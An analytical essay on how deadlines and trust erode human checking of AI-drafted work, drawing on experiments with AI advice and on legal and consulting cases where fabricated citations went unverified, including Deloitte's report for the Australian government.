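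The theory assumes that checking shows a reviewer almost for certain whether an answer is right, but the recruiters in the experiment couldn't check that way. Without AI they were right only 72% of the time, because it is hard to tell from a CV how someone did on a mathematics test. An analyst reviewing the figures in a brief is closer to the theory, since they can open the filing and find out almost for certain whether a revenue figure is correct. Judging whether the brief's argument holds up is more like the recruiters' task, because the analyst has no comparable way to check it.

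The experiment also provides a little evidence about repetition. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 33 seconds on each of the first 16 scored applications and 28 seconds on each of the last 16, and their later decisions were no less accurate. Dell'Acqua suggests that recruiters may have grown tired but also become more efficient at the task. Shorter review times alone therefore don't show that reviewers have stopped paying attention.

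## What deadlines do to checking

A reviewer with no backlog can still run out of time. If a draft arrives at eleven and the client wants it at noon, the reviewer has an hour to check it, even if it is the only draft that week. Lawyers making emergency court filings face the same problem.

Hiring more reviewers would clear a backlog but help less with a single urgent draft. Two people can divide the figures between them, but each has to read the whole report to judge its argument. Some checks also involve waiting. If only a colleague in another time zone knows where a figure came from, nobody can trace it until that colleague is available.

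Reviewers short of time are likely to stop tracing figures to their sources first, as the brief in Lijo's AI experiment illustrates. It contains nine figures, which take 27 minutes to trace at three minutes each, while reading the page takes about two minutes. In ten minutes, a reviewer can read the page, think about its conclusion for two minutes and trace two figures. Four minutes leaves time only to read and think, and one minute is enough to read about half the page. Reading is likely to be the last step dropped because it is quick and because tracing or judging a claim requires reading it first. This order is an inference, since the main experiments on time limits used puzzles with no outside sources to trace.

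Cutting a check short can be the right decision. In the earlier example, where 10% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is 12.3 minutes. If the deadline leaves only four, stopping then saves 8.3 minutes of checking, but errors get through in 4.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%, which adds an average of 21.5 minutes of work per draft. The reviewer should therefore send the brief on time if lateness would do more harm than about 13 minutes of extra work. If a missed error creates a hundred hours of work instead of ten, lateness would have to do as much harm as about four hours of extra work to justify stopping. Reviewers rarely know how much harm a late brief or a missed error would do. But everyone will notice a late brief today, while a wrong figure may not surface for months, so reviewers probably give the deadline too much weight.

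### Why drafting time comes back as an earlier deadline

Managers can easily see that AI speeds up drafting, and many respond by asking for the work sooner. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, write that organisations now expect people to finish in hours what used to take days or weeks. They also quote a senior manager at a multinational who wanted to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. To maintain the team's output, each remaining engineer would have to produce four times as much.

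In their account, someone with little knowledge of a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and send it to an expert for a "sanity check". The expert needs hours to read, correct and rewrite it. Reading alone would take almost an hour and a half at Brysbaert's average speed, assuming 400 words a page. Reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up.

Tate and Yang also say that review has grown from about 20% of the work on such a document to more than 80%. That share could grow even if reviewers spent no more time reviewing. Suppose a report used to take 32 hours to draft and eight to review. If AI cuts the drafting to two hours, review becomes 80% of the work, although the reviewer still spends eight hours on it.

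Even so, the change makes review more vulnerable to deadlines. When the report took 40 hours, a manager who wanted it sooner could look for time to save in the drafting. Now it takes ten hours, two for drafting and eight for review. A manager who wants it in five must cut at least three hours of review, even if drafting becomes instant.

The 80% figure is best treated as an impression. Tate and Yang draw on an industry panel they held for business students and on conversations with organisations, but they don't say how many people they spoke to or give data for the percentages. The article helps explain how the pressure arises, but it can't establish how common that pressure is.

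Pressure can also build without a manager setting a new deadline. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of UC Berkeley studied a 200-person US technology company for eight months, regularly observing work on site and conducting more than 40 interviews. According to Gizmodo, the company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Employees still worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked.

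In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described how this can become a cycle. People produce more because the tools make it easy and even exciting, their extra output becomes the norm, and they then have to keep it up. A company could therefore come to expect faster work without anyone deciding to.

Employees also sent prompts during lunch and ran AI tasks in the background while they reviewed code or attended meetings. This kind of divided attention encourages complacency. Ye told Counts that constant switching and less time to recover could impair judgement and increase errors. Her warning is plausible, but her account includes no measure of errors or review depth, and the research covers only one company.

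### Logic puzzles with a timer

Experiments can vary the time limit while keeping the AI's quality the same. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people online to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants earned one point for the best medicine and half a point for the acceptable one.

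The larger of their two experiments had 316 participants, who each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer that recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each puzzle, though they could take longer. The main results were:

| When the AI gave advice | Average score, without → with timer | Seconds per puzzle, without → with timer | Flawed advice followed, without → with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
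| Never | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person's first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When people got the AI's advice along with the puzzle, as a reviewer gets an AI draft, those under time pressure followed flawed advice (either the wrong medicine or one that was only acceptable) much more often. But their average score hardly fell, and they took little more than half as long. People without AI did much worse under time pressure.

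Relying on the AI was a fairly good way to cope with the timer, because its recommendations alone would have scored 0.70, well above the 0.51 people managed without it. Some of the flawed advice still earned half a point, and a participant could easily confirm that the recommended medicine worked without noticing that a better one existed. A hurried reviewer might similarly confirm that a brief's conclusion is defensible without looking for a stronger one. With a less accurate AI, the same reliance could have lowered scores considerably.

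The other experiment, with 159 people, found a smaller effect. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. They followed flawed advice 56% of the time with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that could be chance. One reason for the small gap may be that people who had worked against the timer kept working quickly once it was gone. If reviewers do the same, a firm that relaxes its deadlines may not get careful checking back straight away, although a 20-minute session is weak evidence about habits over months.

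Time pressure doesn't always make people follow AI more. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Giving them less time for that second decision usually made them follow the AI less. Perhaps people in a hurry tend to keep whatever answer they already have. If so, a hurried reviewer who starts with an AI draft would tend to keep the AI's answer.

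People who followed flawed AI advice most often in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under the timer, these people scored about 55% when they saw the advice immediately and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. A firm may therefore need to choose carefully who reviews its most urgent drafts.

### When the chatbot is wrong

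Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found less evidence that time pressure increases reliance on wrong answers. They gave participants seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot that Shaw and Nave had instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random.

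In the experiment on time pressure, 485 people answered either with no time limit or with 30 seconds per question. Each person also answered one question without access to the chatbot. The table shows the share of correct answers, and its last two rows cover the 315 people who used the chatbot at least twice:

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 46.9% | 32.6% |
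| Chatbot users, when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Chatbot users, when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The time limit lowered accuracy by about the same amount whether the chatbot was right or wrong. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 74.6% of the time with no limit and 72.3% with one, so deadlines can't explain most of that reliance.

But the experiment may understate the effect of the time limit. People had to spend part of their 30 seconds typing a question and reading the reply, whereas a reviewer already has the draft. Shaw and Nave also counted running out of time as a wrong answer. If they also counted it as not following the chatbot, the people who finished may have followed wrong answers more than 72.3% of the time. People also followed right answers less often, down from 80.3% to 67.4%, which fits that explanation, but the difference between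 the two declines was not statistically significant.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. That may overstate what happened. The experiment didn't measure how closely people examined the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot made mistakes that people tend to make themselves, so some participants may have thought about the question and reached the same wrong answer. But the chatbot did mislead some people. In the first experiment, people with access to a wrong chatbot answered only 31.5% of questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for people who had no chatbot.

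A third experiment, with 450 people and no time limit, tested whether payment and feedback would make people check more. One group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all its answers. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy when it was wrong rose from 26.8% to 40.6%.

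That is a substantial improvement, but people given money and feedback still followed most of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, or show whether either would help under a deadline. Reviewers also rarely find out within seconds whether they were right. Participants were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so reviewers may not sense a mistake on their own either.

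### From puzzles to professional deadlines

Both sets of experiments used short puzzles, small payments and people with no professional reputation to protect. The interviews concern real workplaces but don't measure how closely anyone checked. None of this evidence links an actual deadline to measured review depth in a professional firm, so a manager can't use it to predict how many more errors will get through if a report is due on Tuesday instead of Thursday.

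A firm's ordinary records might be misleading about how deadlines affect checking, because urgent drafts differ from routine ones. Urgent drafts may involve harder questions, and a firm may give them to its best reviewers. If those reviewers catch more errors, short deadlines could seem to improve checking.

A fairer test would give the same reviewers similar routine drafts with planted errors and randomly assign some of them the shorter deadline. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors with the normal deadline and 75% with the shorter one, the firm would need roughly 100 planted errors under each deadline to detect the difference reliably. It would also need to record when reviewers opened each draft, since someone with two days to review a report may not start until the last hour.

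## Law: citation checks that were skipped or assumed

Court filings get more scrutiny than most professional documents because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes and judges can look up the cited cases. When a citation is false, the judge may order the lawyers to explain, sometimes under oath, who should have checked it. Their explanations describe failed reviews in unusual detail, although the lawyers are trying to limit their punishment.

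In a large firm, one lawyer typically drafts the filing. A cite-checker, often a junior lawyer or paralegal, then opens each cited case to confirm that it exists, that the quotations match, that it supports the point, and that no later court has overturned it. A supervising lawyer judges the argument, and a lawyer signs the filing. A solo practitioner may have to do all four jobs. US federal courts treat the signature as a promise that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that lawyers must read and confirm the authorities they rely on, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

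### Invented cases and misstated ones

Checking that a case exists takes seconds. Free Law Project, a US non-profit that publishes court records, offers a free lookup tool. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a version for developers that can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the project's database. A failed search doesn't prove that the case is invented, because the database may lack it or the citation may contain a typo. But a lawyer who can't find a case can leave it out.

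Checking whether a real case supports the point it is cited for takes much longer. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a misused case will pass a check in a citator, a tool that shows whether later courts have overturned or weakened a ruling. A reader who only skims the case may also miss the error, because the case often concerns a related area of law. Hicks recommends reading the cited case carefully to catch this kind of mistake.

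Suppose a brief cites 60 cases. Looking them all up takes half an hour at half a minute each. Reading them all takes 21 hours at Brysbaert's average speed if the average ruling is 5,000 words long. Spending ten minutes on the relevant passage of each still takes ten hours. A hurried cite-checker could therefore catch every invented case and still miss most of the misstated ones.

The errors may be shifting towards ones that take longer to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. But NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* points out that lawyers distorted the meaning of cases long before AI. A misstated case in an AI-assisted brief therefore doesn't prove that the AI introduced the mistake, or that lawyers used to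 check more thoroughly.

### How false citations got past reviewers

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, a defence lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Greenberg Traurig reports that 14 of the 60 cases in the brief didn't exist. Looking up ten at random, at half a minute each, would have taken him five minutes and given him a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. He could use legal research tools through a bar library, so lack of time or access is a poor explanation.

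When the judge asked him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and so did a reply brief he proposed while the matter was still open. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on the merits. The judge held that citing cases without reading them would have broken the rules even on the lawyer's own account of events, but didn't object to his use of AI.

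The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a lawyer told the court that a law clerk had caught invented quotations in his first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the original rulings or misrepresented. In May 2026 the judge fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

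The clerk's discovery should have made the lawyer more suspicious of the whole draft, but he believed the corrected version was accurate. An AI can introduce new errors while fixing old ones, so the clerk's check no longer covered the document the lawyer filed.

An Illinois filing went through several experienced lawyers. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes how a partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief for the Chicago Housing Authority. She told the court she knew other partners would review her work, and they did. But the lead counsel said he didn't consider checking cases part of his final review.

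Extra reviewers help catch false citations only if they check the citations. Three reviewers who each independently catch 70% of false citations will together miss fewer than 3%. If all three read only for the argument, they will miss every one, and the firm records three approvals in both cases.

The lead counsel argued that only one of the brief's 58 cited cases was false. Opposing lawyers then identified 14 places where cases didn't support the points made, and the court described these as invented quotations and fabricated holdings (what a court decided). A random check of ten cases would have had only a 17% chance of including the one invented case.

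In December 2025, the court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and an individual lawyer $10,000. These amounts are a poor guide to how bad the review was, because the court considered the review less serious than the lawyers' conduct after they had time to find and disclose the errors. The lawyers also had no good excuse for being unaware of the general risk, since the firm's policy required them to review AI output meticulously and several of them, including the drafter, had published articles about the dangers of not doing so.

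In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a filing with AI-generated errors, including inaccurate citations, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. Boies Schiller Flexner, another firm involved in the case, had spotted the mistakes. Sullivan & Cromwell had an AI policy and a second review, but it said that its lawyers hadn't followed the policy and that the second review hadn't found the false citations. That explanation is consistent with a second reviewer who skipped the citations, checked only some of them, or read only for style.

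Lawyers from outside a court's area often work with a local counsel, a lawyer admitted to that court who may sign papers despite having little part in drafting them. The Straits Times reports on a Mississippi case in which lawyers on both sides filed briefs citing non-existent cases. The judge fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and warned of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel".

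These cases show that lawyers filed documents without an effective check. They can't show that review declined, because they don't establish that the same lawyers used to check more. Workload probably contributes to some failures. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* describes lawyers struggling with busy caseloads, unreliable colleagues, illness and caring for relatives. But a lawyer facing punishment has good reason to mention such pressures, and court records don't show how many equally busy lawyers checked their filings properly.

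### How lawyers describe their own checking

Interviews can reach lawyers who haven't got into trouble. In *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 lawyers who work on matters such as mergers, compliance and contracts instead of court cases. Thirteen had two years' experience or less. Much of their checking is confirming facts about companies from registries, contracts, interviews and site visits. This can be harder than looking up a case. One lawyer explained that something missing from a public database may not exist, or the database may be out of date.

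The lawyers liked using AI for first drafts and for overviews of unfamiliar industries, but they insisted on checking its output. One said every clause needs manual verification. Another traced the AI's interpretations of regulations back to the official text. Participants said this kind of tracing can take longer than verifying by hand.

These answers describe a professional standard that the lawyers may well meet, but Han and colleagues didn't observe their work or test how many errors they caught. The researchers also found participants through personal networks, so the group may not be typical of lawyers.

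The ten lawyers Curl interviewed for *AI is just starting to change the legal profession*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, spoke more openly about checking selectively. They came from seven of the highest-ranked US firms. One senior associate said some clients want cheap work and don't need it to be perfect, so for them he uses more AI and verifies "the important stuff". For a client who wanted every possible argument pursued, he did the work by hand, using AI only to explore creative theories. Another lawyer checked change-of-control clauses carefully, because they can let one party end a contract when the other gets a new owner, but worried less about small mistakes in emails.

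Varying checks in this way is close to the recommended strategy in Lijo's model. This works if lawyers can tell which parts are important and roughly how often the AI gets them wrong. The interviews don't test either condition, so they don't show whether lawyers are saving effort sensibly or trusting the AI too much.

A partner told Curl that corporate lawyers had adopted AI more readily than litigators, whose opponents look for mistakes to exploit. Errors in a contract may not surface until the parties fall out years later, so the relative lack of public scandals about AI-drafted contracts is weak evidence that lawyers check them well.

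As a shortcut, a corporate associate asked the AI for direct quotations and searched for them in the source. This quickly exposes an invented quotation, but the associate will miss an important exception two paragraphs later unless they keep reading. A senior litigation associate found that AI summaries left him unsure of what he didn't know, which made them harder to check. He went back to reading documents in full and used AI only to refresh his memory or supplement his understanding.

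### The verification-value paradox

If careful checking takes this long, AI may not save lawyers much time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that each gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand, because lawyers have a duty to be honest and not to mislead the court. The net value of AI to lawyers is therefore often negligible. Austin (2026), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, gives the argument as a formula:

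Net value of AI = efficiency gains − verification costs

Some of the interviews support this. A senior associate told Curl that he had asked a junior colleague to double-check an AI analysis vital to a case, and the checking took more time than the AI had saved. But this is one anecdote, and the lawyers in both sets of interviews also described tasks where AI saved them time.

Critics reply that the effort of checking depends on the task. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes it as light for low-stakes work and heavy for core legal work. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, argues that Yuvaraj has no data on how long verification takes and that lawyers already verify memos and drafts written by people. If so, the fair comparison is between the total time with AI and the total time without it, including the reading that lawyers would do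 anyway.

An illustration with invented times shows how much the answer can vary:

| Task | Total time by hand | AI drafting | Checking | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite email | 15 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Brief with sources that are easy to check | 10 hours | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Brief with sources that are hard to check | 10 hours | 30 minutes | 9 hours | 30 minutes |
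| The same brief, unchecked | 10 hours | 30 minutes | None | 9.5 hours |

Yuvaraj's conclusion fits the third row, and the critics' conclusion fits the first two. No one can know how many tasks belong in each row without timings from real legal work.

The critique in Slaw also claims that many litigators never read the cases they rely on and use summaries or citations from old filings. This weakens its own argument that verification is already part of the job, because a full check of an AI draft would be extra work for a litigator who has been skipping the reading. A lawyer with more than three decades in practice replied in the comments that he had never seen such habits. He added that AI creates more work, because lawyers can waste a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist.

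Specialised legal software doesn't remove the burden of checking citations, though better tools could reduce it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better, but a lower rate wouldn't by itself make the remaining errors easier to find.

The paradox disappears for a lawyer who skips the checking. In the last row of the table, verification takes no time and the lawyer appears to have saved almost the whole job, like the analyst in Lijo's example who only read the brief. Skipping the check saves two minutes on the email and nine hours on the brief, so lawyers gain most from skipping it when it would take longest. In court work, an error can also do great harm.

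How lawyers are paid affects this temptation. Curl points out that lawyers on a fixed fee earn the same amount if they do less work. Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge for checking, if the client accepts the bill.

In *Flycatcher*, a lawyer filed fake citations without checking them, leaving the opposing lawyer to track them down. In October 2026, the judge ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay $38,877.59 towards that work and other fees and costs.

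Penalties like this could make checking worthwhile again. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) claims that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because failing to check costs more than checking. That may be true of many lawyers, but it depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Nine hours of checking is worth $5,175 at $575 an hour, the rate the *Flycatcher* judge accepted for the opposing lawyer. The $1,000 fine in Louisiana is much less than that. An award of $38,877.59 outweighs the saving from skipping the checks if the chance of having to pay it is above about 13%.

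These sums leave out professional discipline, damage to the lawyer's reputation and harm to the client, which could easily outweigh the fine. But a penalty deters only people who think they might face it. The lawyer in Louisiana believed Claude's output was accurate, so even a much larger fine might not have made him read it.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lecturer in Paris, keeps the best-known count of AI hallucinations in court. His database grew twentyfold in 18 months, from 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). But the number of cases he logs each quarter has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117, with more than five weeks left.

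It would be easy to read the rise as a collapse in checking and the fall as a recovery. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and the count depends on several other things as well:

Recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with errors × share of those the filer misses × share of those that reach the database

Suppose better models cut the share of filings with errors by 60%, while filers' catch rate falls from 90% to 80%. Filers now miss 20% of the faulty filings instead of 10%, but recorded cases still fall by a fifth. That is close to the actual drop between the first and third quarters, so the count could have fallen even while checking got worse. The count could also have risen earlier because more people were using AI, with no change in how carefully they checked.

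Charlotin's database tracks legal decisions, so it misses any false citation that nobody noticed or that no decision mentioned. Opposing lawyers don't always notice them. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges themselves found at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten that misrepresented the law. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why he hadn't raised the errors.

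Judges' offices make the same mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a federal district court in Mississippi issued an order that cited a non-existent ruling and quoted made-up passages from a law. The court acknowledged that a law clerk had used AI and that the draft should never have become an order. In October 2026, an appeals court took the case away from the judge.

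The database probably undercounts misrepresentations of real cases most, because they are harder to detect. LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, analysed 3,609 errors in the US cases and classed 53% as invented citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Nobody has measured the real detection rates, but if courts detected 80% of invented citations and only 20% of misrepresentations, misrepresentations would actually be about twice as common as invented citations.

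Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, given how many documents courts receive. But nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so researchers can't calculate an error rate from the database. They could estimate one for invented cases by running the citations from a large random sample of filings through a lookup tool. To estimate the rate for misstated cases, they would have to read the rulings.

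Hicks writes that most of the decisions in the database involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A British collection has a similar mix. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Some of the entries are only suspected AI errors, and Lee warns that the figures don't establish how often each group makes mistakes.

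People without lawyers may not know that they need to check citations, or how to do it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts, posted on Reddit, of people using AI for legal advice and found no mention of verification in most of them. If more people without lawyers start using chatbots to write their filings, the database will grow even if law firms check as carefully as before.

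The lawyers in the database aren't a representative sample of their profession either. Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers. Small firms may have less help with cite-checking and may use cheaper, less reliable AI tools. But small and solo practices dominate the US legal profession, so they would account for most of the cases even if they checked as well as large firms do.

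## Consulting and finance: reports, models and case files

A consulting project has no opposing party looking for mistakes to exploit. Clients often hire consultants because they lack the time or expertise to do the work themselves, so they are badly placed to check the result. They also see only the finished report, which few outsiders ever see. In *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an assurance statement for the Australian government, Deloitte tells everyone else not to rely on its work and accepts no duty of care to them.

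Many of the claims are also judgements, which a reviewer can't look up. In a company valuation, for example, analysts often estimate what the cash flow after the last forecast year will be worth by multiplying that year's cash flow by (1 + *g*) ÷ (*r* − *g*), where *g* is the long-run growth rate and *r* is the return investors require. If *r* is 8%, raising *g* from 2% to 3% increases the result by 21%. A reviewer can trace last year's revenue to a filing, but no filing contains the right long-run growth rate. If an AI draft uses 3%, the reviewer has to decide whether that is reasonable, and a reviewer in a hurry can easily accept it.

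### The consultant experiment

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested how AI affects this kind of work. Dell'Acqua also ran the experiment with recruiters. Three of the nine authors worked at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group, whose staff took part. The sample was 758 consultants, according to a 2026 summary of the paper by Business Data Solutions. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

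One set of 18 tasks, on developing and launching a product, suited GPT-4. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher.

The researchers chose another task because GPT-4 handled it badly, although it looked like ordinary consulting. To get the right answer, consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of them were right. In the two AI groups, 60.0% and 70.6% were right, an average drop of about 19 percentage points. The AI users were also faster.

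These percentages are historical, since GPT-4 is a 2023 model and current models are far stronger. A current model might well solve the case. Consultants can still meet tasks that a model gets wrong with no outward sign of difficulty, and MIT Sloan reports that GPT-4's limits were not obvious.

The 19-point drop also doesn't measure how often AI leads a firm's consultants to wrong answers, because the researchers looked for a task where it would. If one task in 20 were like this one and AI did not affect accuracy on the rest, the share of right answers across the firm's work would fall by only about one percentage point.

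AI may have misled more consultants on the difficult task than the average suggests. Each consultant worked either with AI or without it, so it is impossible to tell which individuals it misled. If the two AI groups were about the same size, between 19% and 35% of AI users got the case wrong but would have got it right on their own. The higher figure applies if AI also helped everyone who would otherwise have failed to get the case right.

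Lijo's essay has a simple way to weigh extra speed against extra errors:

Break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ increase in the share of tasks with an error

If AI saved an hour on the difficult case, using it would save time overall only if a wrong answer caused less than about five hours of work later (60 minutes divided by 0.19). Wrong advice to a client about its business would usually cause more work than that.

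On the tasks that suited GPT-4, the weaker consultants improved most. Those below the average performance threshold gained 43% over their own earlier scores, compared with 17% for those above it. If the stronger group had started with scores 50% higher than the weaker group's, the gap would have shrunk to about 23%. The improvement is good for the firm, but a narrower gap makes the job harder for a manager who decides how closely to read a memo by how good it looks.

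### Over-trust or low stakes

People who trust an AI too much finish sooner and make more mistakes, as the consultants did on the difficult case. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, concludes that people shouldn't assume a polished answer is well reasoned.

But Lijo points out that the published data can't establish that the consultants trusted the AI too much. His model compares a worker who over-trusts the AI with one who trusts it the right amount, whereas the experiment compared people with AI to people without it. A consultant with an accurate view of GPT-4 might still have checked very little, because a wrong answer in an experiment doesn't harm a client.

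Suppose a consultant would spend at most 30 minutes to avoid a wrong answer, and an error takes 20 minutes on average to find and ten to fix. Finding and fixing the error then takes 30 minutes on average, so the consultant gains nothing by checking, even if the draft is certain to be wrong.

Some consultants may also have checked carefully and still agreed with GPT-4. No single source in the case settled the answer, so checking the draft meant redoing most of the analysis, and someone who has just read a confident argument may interpret the interviews to fit it. The shorter times make long checks less likely but don't rule them out, since AI also saved time on writing.

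Lijo suggests two changes that would help separate over-trust from low stakes. The first is to tell consultants how often the AI fails on this kind of case. If they then checked more, they had probably been trusting it too much. The second is to make a wrong answer have worse consequences for them. If that led to more checking, low stakes were at least part of the reason they had checked so little.

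### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automatically penalises people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in it, according to the Associated Press (2025). He first noticed a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He knew immediately that something was wrong, because he had never heard of the book and its title sounded outside her field, and he alerted the media.

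It took some luck for the report to reach a reader like Rudge. The welfare system was politically contentious, and InnovationAus' *Senate demands release of welfare tech probe* describes the Senate's order to release the report and related correspondence. If the report had stayed inside the department, the false book citation might still be in it.

The report also attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's order in *Amato*, a leading case about an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The order contains neither the sentences nor those paragraphs, as a journalist pointed out in an emailed query released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The report also misspelled the judge's name and gave the case number of an unrelated migration case. Rudge considered the invented quotation more serious than the invented books, because the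 government was relying on the report to judge whether it was complying with the law.

Deloitte explained how the errors arose in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. At the end of the project, the team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI tool, to shorten an existing summary of the *Amato* case and to complete and format the citations. MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

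Completing a citation means supplying facts, and shortening a summary means deciding what to keep, but a busy reviewer could easily regard both jobs as clerical. If someone had checked the references before the AI reformatted them, that check no longer covered the version the client received, much like the law clerk's check in the Louisiana case.

On 1 July, three days before the final report was due, an official at the client department sent Deloitte a list of twelve problems with the draft's footnotes and page numbers, nine of which concerned broken links. The emails don't establish whether that draft already contained the false references. If it did, a reader checking links might have missed them, because the footnotes to Crawford's supposed book had no link to click.

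The final report had at least 141 footnotes. If each took two minutes to look up, checking them all would have taken just under five hours, or about A$1,400 of a consultant's time at A$300 an hour. Deloitte eventually repaid A$97,587, so the check would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of such a refund by even 1.5 percentage points.

As with court filings, checking whether the references supported the report's claims would have taken much longer. One footnote gave a false title for a real article by Terry Carney, a welfare law scholar. The journalist argued that the article opposed the kind of system Deloitte cited it to justify. Deloitte called this conflict "largely academic in nature" and explained why it thought the article was consistent with its recommendation.

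### What is known about Deloitte's internal review

In its September letter, Deloitte wrote that the whole team had received training on the importance of checking AI output against source materials. The team had also reviewed the output, and "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified".

Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion" (Deloitte, 2025). This and the firm's earlier statement can both be true if someone looked at the output but less thoroughly than the firm's rules required.

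Neither letter states who reviewed the citations, how long they spent or whether they opened any sources. The review may have been a rubber stamp or a real check that missed errors. The corrections don't show which, because they could have come from the review of a separate AI tool for analysing computer code, which the September letter also covers.

Deloitte continued to miss errors after the journalist's first questions. On 22 August it told the department that the mistakes affected only the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the invented quotation. Deloitte then carried out a wider review under its chief risk officer and rewrote the *Amato* summary, which was in the main text. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the new version deleted more than a dozen non-existent references and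 footnotes. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), a further corrected version replaced that one in February 2026. The page doesn't list the changes, so they may have been trivial.

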